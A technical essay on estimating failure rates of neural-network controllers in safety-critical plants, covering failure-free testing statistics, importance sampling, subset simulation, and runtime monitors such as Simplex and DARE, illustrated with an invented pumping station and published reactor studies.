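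If the controller fails on demand 100 and the engineers fix the fault and restart the count, they would finish after 4,702 demands in total with the uniform prior. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the old log, count the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing. The total then rises to 9,229, and to 52,320 under the least favourable prior. For some stated beliefs, no amount of further success is enough. For example, if an assessor claims only that the program probably has no faults, a single failure reduces her guaranteed chance of future success to zero.

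### Two thousand runs of a reactor simulator

An experiment on reactor control shows how much tests without a failure can establish when they are easy to run. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 360 million parameters to move the control rods of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. Given the current and target power, the model outputs a position, start time and speed for each of two banks of rods. The KOMODO simulator then carries out the command and returns the final power.

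The revised paper gives results for three versions of the model, trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 example manoeuvres and run 2,000 times each.

| Training examples | Runs within 1% of target | Runs within 5% | Runs more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

If all 2,000 runs of the last version count as independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the probability of an error above 10% is 1 − 0.05^(1/2000), or 0.15% per run. A reactor that made one such manoeuvre a day could then miss its target by more than 10% about once every two years and still be consistent with the test results.

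The figure depends on how failure is defined. Lee and colleagues say that errors above 10% would trigger protective actions in a real reactor, but their main criterion for success is 5%. By the 5% criterion, the best version failed in 53 runs, which raises the upper limit on its failure rate more than twentyfold, to about 3.3%. Of those 53 failures, 52 were among the 75 runs in which the model moved both banks at the same time. None of those 75 runs had an error above 10%, but with so few runs, the upper limit on the chance of such an error in that kind of manoeuvre is still about 4%.

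The paper is inconsistent about the size of the largest errors. One passage gives a worst case below 2% for the best version, which can't be right if 53 runs were more than 5% off, and another gives a 99th percentile of 7.22%. The paper consistently reports that no runs were more than 10% off.

Lee and colleagues limit their claim to reliability "under the sampled distribution". They did not test sensor faults, degraded equipment or other abnormal conditions, and the model's commands come with no estimate of uncertainty. They do not consider the model ready to run a plant by itself, and suggest using it alongside monitors and other protections. These limits matter more than the choice between 0.15% and 3.3%, because a reactor's risk assessment deals largely with the conditions they did not test.

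### When 1,500 entries are fewer than 1,500 tests

Similar doubts apply to a log from a real plant. Suppose a storm knocks out the same pump five times in an hour, with the tanks at the same level each time. The log gains five entries, but all five test the controller in nearly the same situation. If the whole log consists of such clusters, 1,500 entries count as about 300 independent tests. The limit on *p* then rises from 0.002 to 0.01, five times the limit the city needs.

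A simple model of this dependence adds one number, *λ*, the chance that a failure on one demand leads to another on the next. For a long clean run, the limit becomes roughly 3/[*n*(1 − *λ*)], and a *λ* of 0.8 again gives 0.01. The analyst can't estimate *λ* from a clean log, because it has no failure that another could follow. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change conservative results considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives least favourable priors for such cases, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't need to assume independence. At the station, an assessor who dropped that assumption would have to state and defend a belief about *λ* instead.

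The tests must also match the operating profile. About once a year, hydrants open while a pump is out, so a 30-year log without a failure contains about 30 such cases. That is only enough to put an upper limit of 9.5% on the controller's error rate in that situation. This has little effect on the overall limit while such cases make up 2% of disturbances. If they become three times as common, as in the earlier example, they could by themselves contribute 0.06 × 0.095 = 0.0057 to *p*. That is nearly three times the city's requirement, and the 30-year log would not rule it out.

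A simulator can produce 1,500 disturbances far faster than they would occur in a city, and engineers who choose the runs well can reach a given limit with fewer of them. Such a limit describes the controller in the simulated plant. He and colleagues warn that differences between simulation and reality can lead engineers to underestimate the risk, so engineers need to estimate the simulator's error separately. Every run in Lee and colleagues' main experiment began with the rods in the same two positions, so the 0.15% covers a range of target powers from a single starting point.

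A person or program also has to judge whether a failure occurred. If the station's log records an error only when the relay trips, it will miss an unsafe increase in pump speed that did no harm because another hydrant opened a moment later. A judge that overlooks half of all unsafe commands at random doubles the limit on *p*. If the judge always overlooks one kind of unsafe command, no number of tests without a failure can limit the probability of that kind. For example, a judge that checks only the pressure limits will miss slow pressure swings within those limits that crack a pipe. Lee and colleagues received only the final power from KOMODO, so they would have counted a run as a success even if the power had risen far above the target before settling.

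Finally, the 3/*n* rule assumes that every test is of the same controller. Few operators would keep a network unchanged for 30 years. If the station's engineers retrain it every year, each version meets about 50 disturbances, and a year without a failure limits *p* only to 5.8%, 29 times the requirement.

### Evidence from before a retraining

The engineers would like to count the old version's test record towards the new one. Zhao and colleagues show that how much of it counts depends on *φ*, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven the 69 million failure-free miles it needed. If *φ* is 1, all of those miles count for the new version, and it needs none of its own. If *φ* is 0.99, it needs 19 million failure-free miles of its own.

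If *φ* is 0.8, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed when it was assessed from scratch. This is because the two calculations start from different beliefs. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its design goal. She has claimed only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old, which leaves a 20% chance that it is worse, possibly much worse. If she has the same direct grounds for confidence in the new version, she can assess it from scratch and will need less testing.

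The same pattern holds at the station. Suppose the old controller has handled 415 disturbances without a failure, and the assessor began with 90% confidence that it met its design goal. If *φ* is 0.99, the retrained controller would need to handle about 120 further disturbances, which would take two and a half years. If *φ* is 0.8, it would need to handle about 1,090, which would take 22 years, compared with eight years for a fresh start.

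A *φ* of 0.99 is hard to justify for a neural network. Retraining raised *p* in the earlier station example, and Lee and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a variant of their reactor model on two starting positions of the rods instead of one, with an input indicating which applied. From the original position, the share of runs within 5% of the target rose from 97.4% to 99.6%, but the share within 1% fell from 92.0% to 67.3%. The largest error was 10.5%, so the record of no errors above 10% did not carry over. From the new position, the largest error was 21.2%. Whether the variant was "no worse" depends on which of these figures matter for the plant.

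One argument for keeping old evidence after retraining a controller is that a conventional safety system, which retraining does not change, determines most of the plant's overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues offer this argument as a first approximation for cars, but caution that changing the learned component also changes the failures the safety system has to catch. For example, the station's relay may have stopped every unsafe command from the old controller because the pressure rose slowly each time. Its record would then be weaker evidence that it can stop a new version whose errors raise the pressure quickly.

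Evidence that doesn't depend on the weights still holds after retraining. The log still shows how often each kind of disturbance arises, and the inspection records for the relay and the relief valve remain valid. Engineers can also replay the recorded disturbances with the new network, but they need a simulator because different commands would have led to different pressures. A replay without a failure gives some support for a higher *φ*, unless the engineers used the same log to train the new version.

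## Searching simulators for rare failures

The pumping station's test requires 1,500 disturbances, which a simulator can run in about a day at one minute each. Without the relay and the relief valve, the test requires 15 million disturbances, which would take more than 28 years on one computer. Arief (2025), in the lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, estimates that the simulation needed for aircraft-level safety would take five years with 16 simulations in parallel. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to steer a simulator towards failures so that they need fewer runs.

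### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

In an adversarial search, a program simulates a disturbance and uses the result to pick another that brings the plant closer to failure. At the station, it might start with a fire crew closing hydrants, find that the pressure peaks higher when the tanks are full, and after 200 runs arrive at a disturbance that bursts the main.

The engineers then know that *p* isn't zero. They can retrain the network on that case, and they must reopen any exclusion based on the assumption that it couldn't happen. Because the search chose its disturbances for their severity, one failure in 200 runs doesn't mean that *p* is 0.005. The disturbance that caused this failure might arise every year or once in a million years.

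A search that finds no failures is just as uninformative about *p*. The 3/*n* rule applies only to runs sampled from the operating profile, so 1,500 search runs without a failure don't give an upper bound of 0.002 on *p*. The search may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three separate tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, *p*. The most likely failure is a good place to start repairs, but *p* includes all failures, and a thousand unlikely ones can have a higher combined probability than the most likely one. The publisher's description of *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook due out as an e-book in November, also lists falsification and failure probability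 estimation as different techniques.

An engineer can also make failures more common by changing the simulated world, for instance by making fires break out ten times as often. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, warn that probabilities from such an accelerated process may mislead. The failure rate in a simulated city with ten times the fires does not apply to the real city unless the engineer corrects for the change.

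### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes that correction. The analyst replaces the operating profile *P* with a second profile *Q* that favours dangerous disturbances, and draws her runs from *Q*. Whenever a run ends in failure, she counts it as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a failure instead of a whole one. If *Q* made that disturbance 25 times too common, the failure counts as 1/25. She then averages over all *n* runs:

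*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) · *f*(*xᵢ*), with *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

Here *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *p̂* is the estimate of *p*. The estimate averages to the true *p* over many repetitions, provided *Q* gives some probability to every situation in the failure region.

The combination of open hydrants and a lost pump makes up 2% of the station's disturbances and contributes 0.001 to *p*. Suppose the analyst estimates that contribution from 10,000 runs, using a *Q* in which half the disturbances are of this kind.

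| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the combination | 200 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures among them | 10 | 250 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 |
| Estimate | 10/10,000 = 0.001 | 250 × 0.04/10,000 = 0.001 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 32% | 6% |

Both methods give the same answer on average, but an estimate based on 250 failures is more precise than one based on 10. About 390 runs from *Q* would be as accurate as 10,000 plain ones.

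Most of the benefit disappears if the analyst uses the same *Q* to estimate the whole of *p*. Other kinds of disturbance contribute another 0.0005 to *p*. They make up 98% of real disturbances but only half of the runs, so each of their failures has a weight of 1.96. In 10,000 runs she can expect two or three such failures, which together account for a third of the estimate. The typical error is 21%, compared with 26% for plain sampling. Importance sampling works well when *Q* favours every kind of failure that matters, but an analyst who is using the simulator to search for failures usually doesn't know all of those kinds in advance.

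The ideal *Q* would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every run would have a weight of *p*, so one run would be enough to determine *p*. Nobody can construct this *Q* without already knowing *p*, so practical methods approximate it in rounds. The cross-entropy method, for example, refits *Q* after each round to the most dangerous runs so far.

Long simulations cause a further problem because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A disturbance at the station lasts several minutes, with sensor noise and changes in demand at every step. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.9 per step gives the run a weight of about 0.00003, while a weight of 1.1 per step gives it almost 14,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*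 (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that existing methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions, and proposes an adaptive method that chooses disturbances based on the current state of the system.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. The analyst needs a score that shows how close each run came to disaster, and the peak pressure in the main will do. If *F*₁ is the event that the pressure passes a first threshold, *F*₂ that it passes a higher one, and *F*ₘ that the main bursts, then

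*p* = *P*(*F*₁) · *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) · … · *P*(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability of passing one threshold given that the run has passed the one below. A probability of one in a million becomes six factors of one in ten, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate each one.

Suppose the main bursts at 12 bar. The analyst simulates 1,000 disturbances from the operating profile and keeps the 100 with the highest pressure peaks, all above 7 bar. She then makes small random changes to these disturbances and simulates the new versions. A new version replaces the old one only if its peak also exceeds 7 bar and it passes a second acceptance rule, which keeps the disturbances' relative frequencies consistent with the operating profile. After 900 such runs she again has 1,000 disturbances, all with peaks above 7 bar, and the top 100 exceed 8 bar. If each round raises the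 threshold by one bar, the sixth threshold is 12 bar, and the estimate of *p* is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

The whole chain takes 5,500 runs, or about four days at a minute each. If the runs in every round were independent, the typical error would be about 23%. But the altered disturbances resemble the ones they came from, and if this doubles the variance, the error rises to about a third. Plain sampling would need about 9 million runs to reach that accuracy, around 1,700 times as many.

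Engineers have used the method to study passive cooling in reactors and failures in power networks, where the score usually changes smoothly as conditions get worse. With a neural network controller, the score can jump instead. The controller might hold the pressure at 6 bar for almost every disturbance and drive it to 12 in a narrow set of cases, with nothing in between. Disturbances close to those cases would still give about 6 bar and would not rank among the top 100, so the chain would move toward higher scores elsewhere and miss the failures.

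### DeepMind's experiments of 2018

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested both search and estimation on two programs trained by reinforcement learning. The first drove a simulated car, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The second kept a simulated human body with 21 joint movements upright, and a failure was a fall. Better-trained versions of the second program failed so rarely that the researchers had almost no failures to learn from, so they used training records, in which earlier, weaker versions had failed often. They trained a separate network on these records to predict how likely the program was to fail from any starting condition.

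One method searches for a failure by drawing a batch of starting conditions, simulating the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating these steps until a simulation ends in failure. It then estimates the failure rate by importance sampling, using the same predictions to build the proposal distribution *Q*.

| | Car | Human body |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
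| Runs to find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five trained programs. The last two give the number of runs needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

For the simulated human body, the search used about 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing, while the estimate used only 34 times fewer than plain sampling. The estimate needed more runs because it has to cover all the ways of falling in the right proportions, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. A simpler search that replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training did much worse than the guided one on the human body, and in one case found no failures. The program had learned to handle those cases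 but still had the underlying weakness.

The researchers also compared 50 versions of the human-body program. Under plain testing, 36 of them never failed, so those tests could not rank them. With importance sampling, the researchers found a version more than three times as reliable. A water company choosing among several retrained networks faces the same problem, and a rough estimate is useful for that choice even if it is too rough for a risk assessment.

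The method assumes that weak versions of the controller fail in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the failures are nothing alike, and that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor misses some starting conditions. They could check their estimates because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the body. At the station without barriers, a comparable check on a failure rate near the limit would take hundreds of millions of runs, and importance sampling was supposed to avoid running that many.

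### A failure region the sampler misses

Suppose the engineers have built a much better controller for a station with no relay and no relief valve. The controller has two failure regions they don't know about. One contains hydrants closing all at once while the tanks are full, and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per disturbance. The other contains a factory shutting its intake just as a pump restarts, and has a probability of 1 in a million per disturbance. The true *p* is therefore 1.01 in a million, about five times the limit of 2 in ten million.

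A search finds a failure in the smaller region. The engineers then carry out 20,000 runs, half from the ordinary operating profile and half from a set of disturbances similar to the failure they found. That set has a probability of 1 in ten million, and the controller fails in a tenth of it. They see about 1,000 failures, each with a weight of 2 in ten million:

*p̂* = 1,000 × 0.0000002 / 20,000 = 0.00000001

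The scatter among the runs gives a 95% interval of about 6% on either side of the estimate. The limit is almost 19 times the interval's upper end, so the engineers report a pass. Their estimate is 100 times too low, despite the thousand observed failures and the narrow interval.

The 10,000 runs from the ordinary profile were meant to catch unexpected failures, but there is only a 1% chance that any of them falls in the larger region. If one did, its weight would be 2, and the estimate would rise to about 0.0001, or 500 times the limit. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates would average out to the right answer, with 99 estimates of 1 in 100 million for every one of 1 in 10,000. But the engineers run the test only once, so they will probably get the estimate of 1 in 100 million, which is far too low.

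*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can underestimate the probability of failure even in a very simple case. The input is a single number that follows a bell curve, failures lie in both tails, and the sampler is centred on one tail. Unless the number of runs is enormous, the estimate settles on the probability of that tail alone, and the error calculated from the runs looks small because they include no failures from the other tail.

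They then tested standard methods on a two-dimensional example with 30,000 runs each. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve as its *Q* gave estimates about 50% too low, although its calculated error was under 5% for most settings. A variant of subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but an engineer has to know that two are enough. The station's estimate is much further off because its engineers missed a region 100 times larger than the one they found.

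### Upper bounds and their price

One remedy is to make the interval account for what the runs could have missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share *α* of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary profile, as the station's engineers did. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − *α*). With confidence 1 − *β*, the failure probability is at most

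*p̂* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*n*) + 7 ln(2/*β*) / [3(*n* − 1)(1 − *α*)]

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for rare runs with large weights that never turned up. For the station's 20,000 runs, with an *α* of one half and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.00086, more than 4,000 times the limit. The engineers would have had no grounds to report a pass.

This protection requires many runs, because the last term depends on the number of runs and not on their outcomes. Bringing that term below 2 in ten million takes at least 43 million runs, nearly three times the 15 million failure-free runs that plain testing needs. If half the runs are aimed at a suspected region, it takes 86 million.

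Dietrich and colleagues do report savings, but for far more common failures. In a simulation of a quadrotor drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% for plain sampling. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the assurance company that took part in the research, describes the workflow as finding the likely failure region, targeting it and certifying the result. At the failure rates required of a plant without barriers, certifying the result would use up all the simulation runs that targeting saved.

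The method of Arief and colleagues gets an upper bound from fewer runs by assuming that if one disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as extreme in every respect does too. Under this assumption, if a run is safe, every milder disturbance is also safe. For example, if the station's controller copes with a 60% drop in demand when the tanks are 80% full, it also copes with a 40% drop when they are half full, so there is no need to simulate the second case.

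The analyst collects safe and failed runs from any sampler, marks every disturbance milder than a safe run as safe, and treats all the rest as failures. An unexplored region therefore counts as a failure until a safe run clears it. She then trains a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and shifts that boundary until everything on the safe side has been cleared. Finally, she estimates the probability of this enlarged failure set by importance sampling. An optimiser finds every local corner of the set where failure is most likely, so that *Q* covers them all. It can do this because the analyst knows the boundary of the enlarged set exactly, though she never knows the boundary of the true one.

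In the two-dimensional example, the bounds always contained the true value. A version of the method without the neural network gave bounds up to 100 times looser, because its boundary had far too many corners.

The method also requires a known operating profile without heavy tails, meaning that the probability of disturbances must fall quickly as they become more extreme. An analyst can roughly check this against records. The assumption about shape is harder to accept for a learned controller. In a fixed-rule pump system, a bigger drop in demand usually causes a higher peak in pressure. But a neural network trained on many 60% drops and hardly any 40% drops may handle the bigger drop well and the smaller one badly. The method would then treat the 40% drop as safe because the 60% run was safe, even though the 40% drop bursts the main, and the upper bound could be too low.

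The assumption is false if any run fails under milder conditions than a run that stays safe, so the analyst should look for such pairs before relying on the bound. If 10,000 runs contain no such pair, the assumption may still be false in a region with a probability of one in a million.

### Physics the simulator lacks

All of these methods estimate how often the controller fails in the simulator. He et al. point out that this estimate depends on approximations of both the system and its environment. Either can be wrong on its own. The station's simulator might model the pumps accurately but use a poor record of fires, or the reverse.

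Engineers can account for some of the gap between the simulator and the real system by varying uncertain parameters from run to run. If the real pumps take anywhere from two to ten seconds to reach a new speed, the simulator can draw a different response time for each run. Dietrich and colleagues do this by treating uncertain parameters as part of the starting conditions. For parts of the environment that react to the system under test, He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is still reasonable. A pressure-regulating valve further down the main, unlike rain, reacts to the station's controller, so the engineers might let the simulated valve close at the worst moment its design allows.

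A simulator search can miss every failure if a parameter that nobody thinks to vary has the wrong value. In another experiment, Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting positions and speeds from which a car braking at 8 m/s² should always be able to stop behind another. In a simulator with the same braking, no start in that set would end in a crash, however many the engineers tried. When the researchers reduced the braking to 3 m/s², a typical figure for motorway driving, 0.845% of the starts ended in a crash.

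A missing mechanism is worse than a wrong value, because there is no parameter to vary. The invented station, for example, leaves out pressure waves. In a steel pipe, abruptly changing the water's speed by one metre per second can send out a wave that changes the pressure by about 10 bar, enough to burst a main that runs at 6 bar and fails at 12. A simulator without the wave would show only a brief dip in flow. An adversarial search would therefore not be steered toward abrupt commands, and a billion runs would not produce one such burst.

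Suppose the engineers see a 1% chance that their simulator lacks a mechanism by which the controller would burst the main in one disturbance out of 10,000. This doubt adds 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, to their expected value of *p*. That amount alone is five times the limit, and running more simulations does not reduce it.

Comparing the simulator with the plant can reduce its errors, but the pumping station's ordinary records may not be enough. A log that stores the pressure once a minute will miss a pressure wave that passes in seconds, as the simulator does. To detect the wave, the engineers would have to fit a fast pressure recorder to the main and deliberately stop a pump, at a pressure low enough that the wave would not break the pipe.

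## Monitors, fallback controllers and operators as barriers

Engineers who can't show that a learned controller's *p* is low enough can add devices that catch its unsafe commands. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the controller's inputs or commands during operation. When the monitor rejects a command, a fallback controller takes over, which usually follows fixed rules and is somewhat less efficient. The engineers then have to show that the monitor and the fallback controller work, which should be easier because both can be much simpler than a neural network.

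### How much gets past a monitor

To stop an unsafe command at the pumping station, the monitor must detect it, and the fallback controller must then take over in time to keep the pressure down. Let *d* be the probability of detection, and *t* the probability that the takeover succeeds after a detection. The probability that a disturbance produces an unsafe command that gets past both is

*p* × (1 − *d* × *t*)

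Suppose the monitor detects 95% of unsafe commands and 99% of takeovers succeed. Then about 6% of unsafe commands (1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595) get through to the relay and the relief valve. The city needs the whole product to be at most 0.002, so *p* can be as high as 0.002/0.0595, or about 0.034. That allows about one unsafe command in 30 disturbances instead of one in 500. By the 3/*n* rule, the engineers can show this with about 90 disturbances without an unsafe command, which takes less than two years of service instead of 30.

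However, they now have to test the monitor too. To show with 95% confidence that *d* is at least 0.95, they need the monitor to detect 59 unsafe commands in a row. A controller with a *p* of 0.0015 issues one unsafe command about every 13 years, so collecting 59 at the station would take almost 800 years. The engineers have to feed the monitor simulated unsafe commands instead. These should resemble the ones this controller issues, because a monitor that catches every sudden jump in pump speed may still miss an increase that goes on slightly too long.

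### Simplex and the safe set

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). It was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update controllers while the equipment was running (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

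In a simple illustration of the principle, a fast but untrusted program sorts a list, and a short checker tests whether the result is in order and has lost no entries. If the check fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the original list, so the final result is always right, however bad the fast program is.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback controller need not do everything the learned one does, as long as it can keep the plant safe or make it safe again. At the pumping station, the fallback could be a plain PID loop that uses more electricity than the learned controller.

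After a bad command to a pump, nobody can go back to the original pressure. An action that breaks no limit now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback controller could still prevent failure after the next command. The safe set consists of the states from which it could.

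For a simplified station, an engineer can write the safe set down. Suppose the relay trips at 8 bar, and the fallback controller can slow a rise in pressure by 0.1 bar per second, every second. If the pressure *P* is rising at *r* bar per second when the fallback controller takes over, it will climb by another *r*²/0.2 bar before it levels off, much as a car travels on after the driver brakes. The state is safe if

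*P* + *r*²/0.2 ≤ 8

If the pressure is 6 bar and rising by 0.5 bar per second, it would peak at 7.25 bar. At 7 bar and the same rate, it would peak at 8.25 bar, above the 8 bar limit, so the relay will trip even though the pressure is still 1 bar below that limit.

Now suppose the pressure is 6 bar and rising at 0.5 bar per second, and the learned controller issues a command that would increase the rate to 0.6 bar per second over the next second. The pressure would then be 6.55 bar, and the peak after a takeover would be 6.55 + 0.36/0.2 = 8.35 bar. A Simplex monitor rejects the command and hands control to the fallback controller. A safety filter leaves the learned controller in control and changes its command as little as possible. Here it would limit the rate to about 0.54 bar per second, which gives a peak of 8 bar.

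Real plants need more general methods of finding the safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns a value to every state of a plant model. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the value is zero or positive where some sequence of commands can avoid failure, and negative where none can. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that this method works on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs a trillion.

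Barrier functions need less computation. An engineer finds a function whose value guarantees that the plant can't leave a certain set of states. That set is usually smaller than the true safe set, and the function can be hard to find. Predictive filters plan a short sequence of commands at every step and accept a command only if the plan ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe.

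Overestimating the safe set is dangerous, while underestimating it makes the monitor switch to a fallback controller too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces early switching by computing many safe sets in advance, for different conditions and several fallback controllers, and choosing among them during operation. Methods that do all the computation during operation may not finish before the next command is due. In tests, the choice took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The tests used a small wheeled robot with two error variables, so the design would need new calculations and tests for a plant.

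Safety filters can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set and wear out the equipment. At a pumping station, this switching could also crack an old pipe.

Every safe set depends on a model of the plant. If worn pumps mean the fallback controller can reduce the rate of pressure rise by only 0.05 bar per second each second, a pressure that starts at 6 bar and rises at 0.5 bar per second will peak at 8.5 bar instead of 7.25. The monitor would accept this starting state even though the fallback controller can no longer keep the pressure below the limit.

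### Three kinds of monitor

In its work for the British nuclear regulator, Adelard sorts monitors by what they check. An environment monitor checks whether the inputs are within the AI's design range. A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty, and a behaviour monitor keeps the outputs within known bounds. The Simplex monitor is mainly a behaviour monitor, though it also needs sensor readings.

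Adelard's architecture has three overlapping regions. In the *safe region* the system causes no harm, and in the *effective region* tests and specifications indicate that the AI performs well. The *operational envelope*, which covers normal use, should lie inside both. For the station's controller, a state at 5 bar with all the tanks half empty might be safe but lie outside the effective region because the simulator never produced it. The monitor should act in that state, before the pressure becomes dangerous. In practice the effective region has no clear boundary, since a network can fail on an isolated input in the middle of it.

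Adelard expects a monitor to hand control to a person in most cases, because a plant with a good conventional controller would have little reason to use AI. That is too pessimistic for the pumping station, where a PID loop can hold the pressure, though at a higher cost. It fits Yokkaichi better, because engineers there had tried and failed to automate the valves by conventional means.

### DARE, a monitor based on training data

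DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation), from Idaho National Laboratory, is an environment monitor that also takes the network's output into account. Shorthill and colleagues assume that a network deserves trust only near its training data. For each new input *x′* and the network's prediction *y′*, DARE finds the *N* nearest training examples and computes a score:

*r* = *Q* · (1/*N*) Σ *K*((*x′*, *y′*), (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*))

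*Q* measures how well the network does on its own training data. *K* measures how close a training example is, and is 1 for an exact match. By default it is exp(−2*D*), where *D* is a scaled distance. An engineer sets the scale by choosing an interpolation length for each quantity, and *K* falls to 0.2 at half that length. With a length of 20°C, a training example that differs only in one temperature has a *K* of 0.2 if the difference is 10°C and 0.5 if it is 4.3°C. If *r* is below a threshold, the control system discards the prediction and uses another method.

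Including the network's prediction makes the check stricter. In the study's example, the coolant above the core is at 520°C and flows at 350 kg per second, and many training examples are close to those two readings. But if the network predicts a fuel temperature of 690°C, the score is zero, because fuel that hot occurred in training only with hotter coolant and much lower flow.

The researchers tested DARE on simulated accidents in the experimental reactor EBR-II, in which one of two coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. A neural network uses the coolant flow and the temperature above the core to estimate the temperature at the centre of the fuel, which thermocouples generally can't measure. The researchers trained the network on 125 simulated transients, then used three test sets of 255 transients each. The network made 2,000 predictions per transient, and those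 within 10°C counted as correct. The threshold for *r* was 0.5, *N* was 3, and the interpolation lengths were 20°C and 20 kg per second.

| Test set | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 383,643 | 46,227 | 80,130 | 0 |
| Hotter fuel | 161,077 | 240,333 | 108,590 | 0 |
| Colder fuel | 209,976 | 178,829 | 121,195 | 0 |

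The second row corrects an apparent error. Shorthill and colleagues list all 348,923 rejected predictions in the hotter set as correct, but their count for the network without DARE includes 108,590 wrong predictions. By that count, DARE rejected about 60% of the correct predictions in the hotter set, not the 68.4% they report. The figures for the other two sets are 11% and 46%.

DARE accepted none of the roughly 310,000 wrong predictions. Neighbouring predictions in a transient are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, so applying the 3/*n* rule to all 310,000 doesn't establish a miss rate of one in 100,000. If each of the 765 transients counts as one test, the upper limit on the chance that DARE accepts a wrong prediction somewhere in a transient is about 0.4%.

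The perfect record also depended on the interpolation lengths. With the lengths that worked best on the training data, about 27 kg per second and 23°C, DARE accepted around 500 wrong predictions in the first test set. The researchers conclude that engineers should leave a margin instead of using the optimal lengths.

DARE rejected predictions most often in the more severe accidents. In the hotter set, it rejected 68% of all predictions, right or wrong, so another method would have had to supply the fuel temperature for most of the accident. A plant with this monitor would depend mainly on its fallback in the situations that matter most to a risk assessment.

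When a temperature sensor's reading drifted upward by 0.1°C per second during one transient, DARE rejected all 1,310 predictions that were out of tolerance, along with 376 correct ones. But the researchers let only one input drift at a time, and DARE would give a high score to a false reading that happened to match other training examples.

**Probability or similarity score.** Shorthill and colleagues describe *r* as the probability that the network does its job on a single input. If *r* were calibrated, about 30% of predictions with an *r* of 0.3 would be correct, and fewer than half of all predictions with an *r* below 0.5 would be. Every rejected prediction in the table had an *r* below 0.5, yet 69% of those in the hotter set and 60% of those in the colder set were correct. In the set similar to the training data, 37% were correct, which is consistent with calibration.

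The score also changes with the engineer's settings. A prediction that is 4.3°C from its nearest training examples in one temperature scores 0.5 with an interpolation length of 20°C but 0.06 with a length of 5°C, which the researchers also tried, even though the network and its chance of being right are the same. They set *Q* to 1 in these tests, so *r* measured only similarity.

Shorthill and colleagues tried using 1 − *r* as a failure rate in a standard reliability formula. With an *r* of 0.95, the formula gives a reliability of only 5% after 60 inputs. They object that software doesn't degrade with use, suggest averaging *r* instead, and concede that this version may be incomplete. Adelard's stricter advice is never to interpret confidence values as probabilities or base reliability calculations on them.

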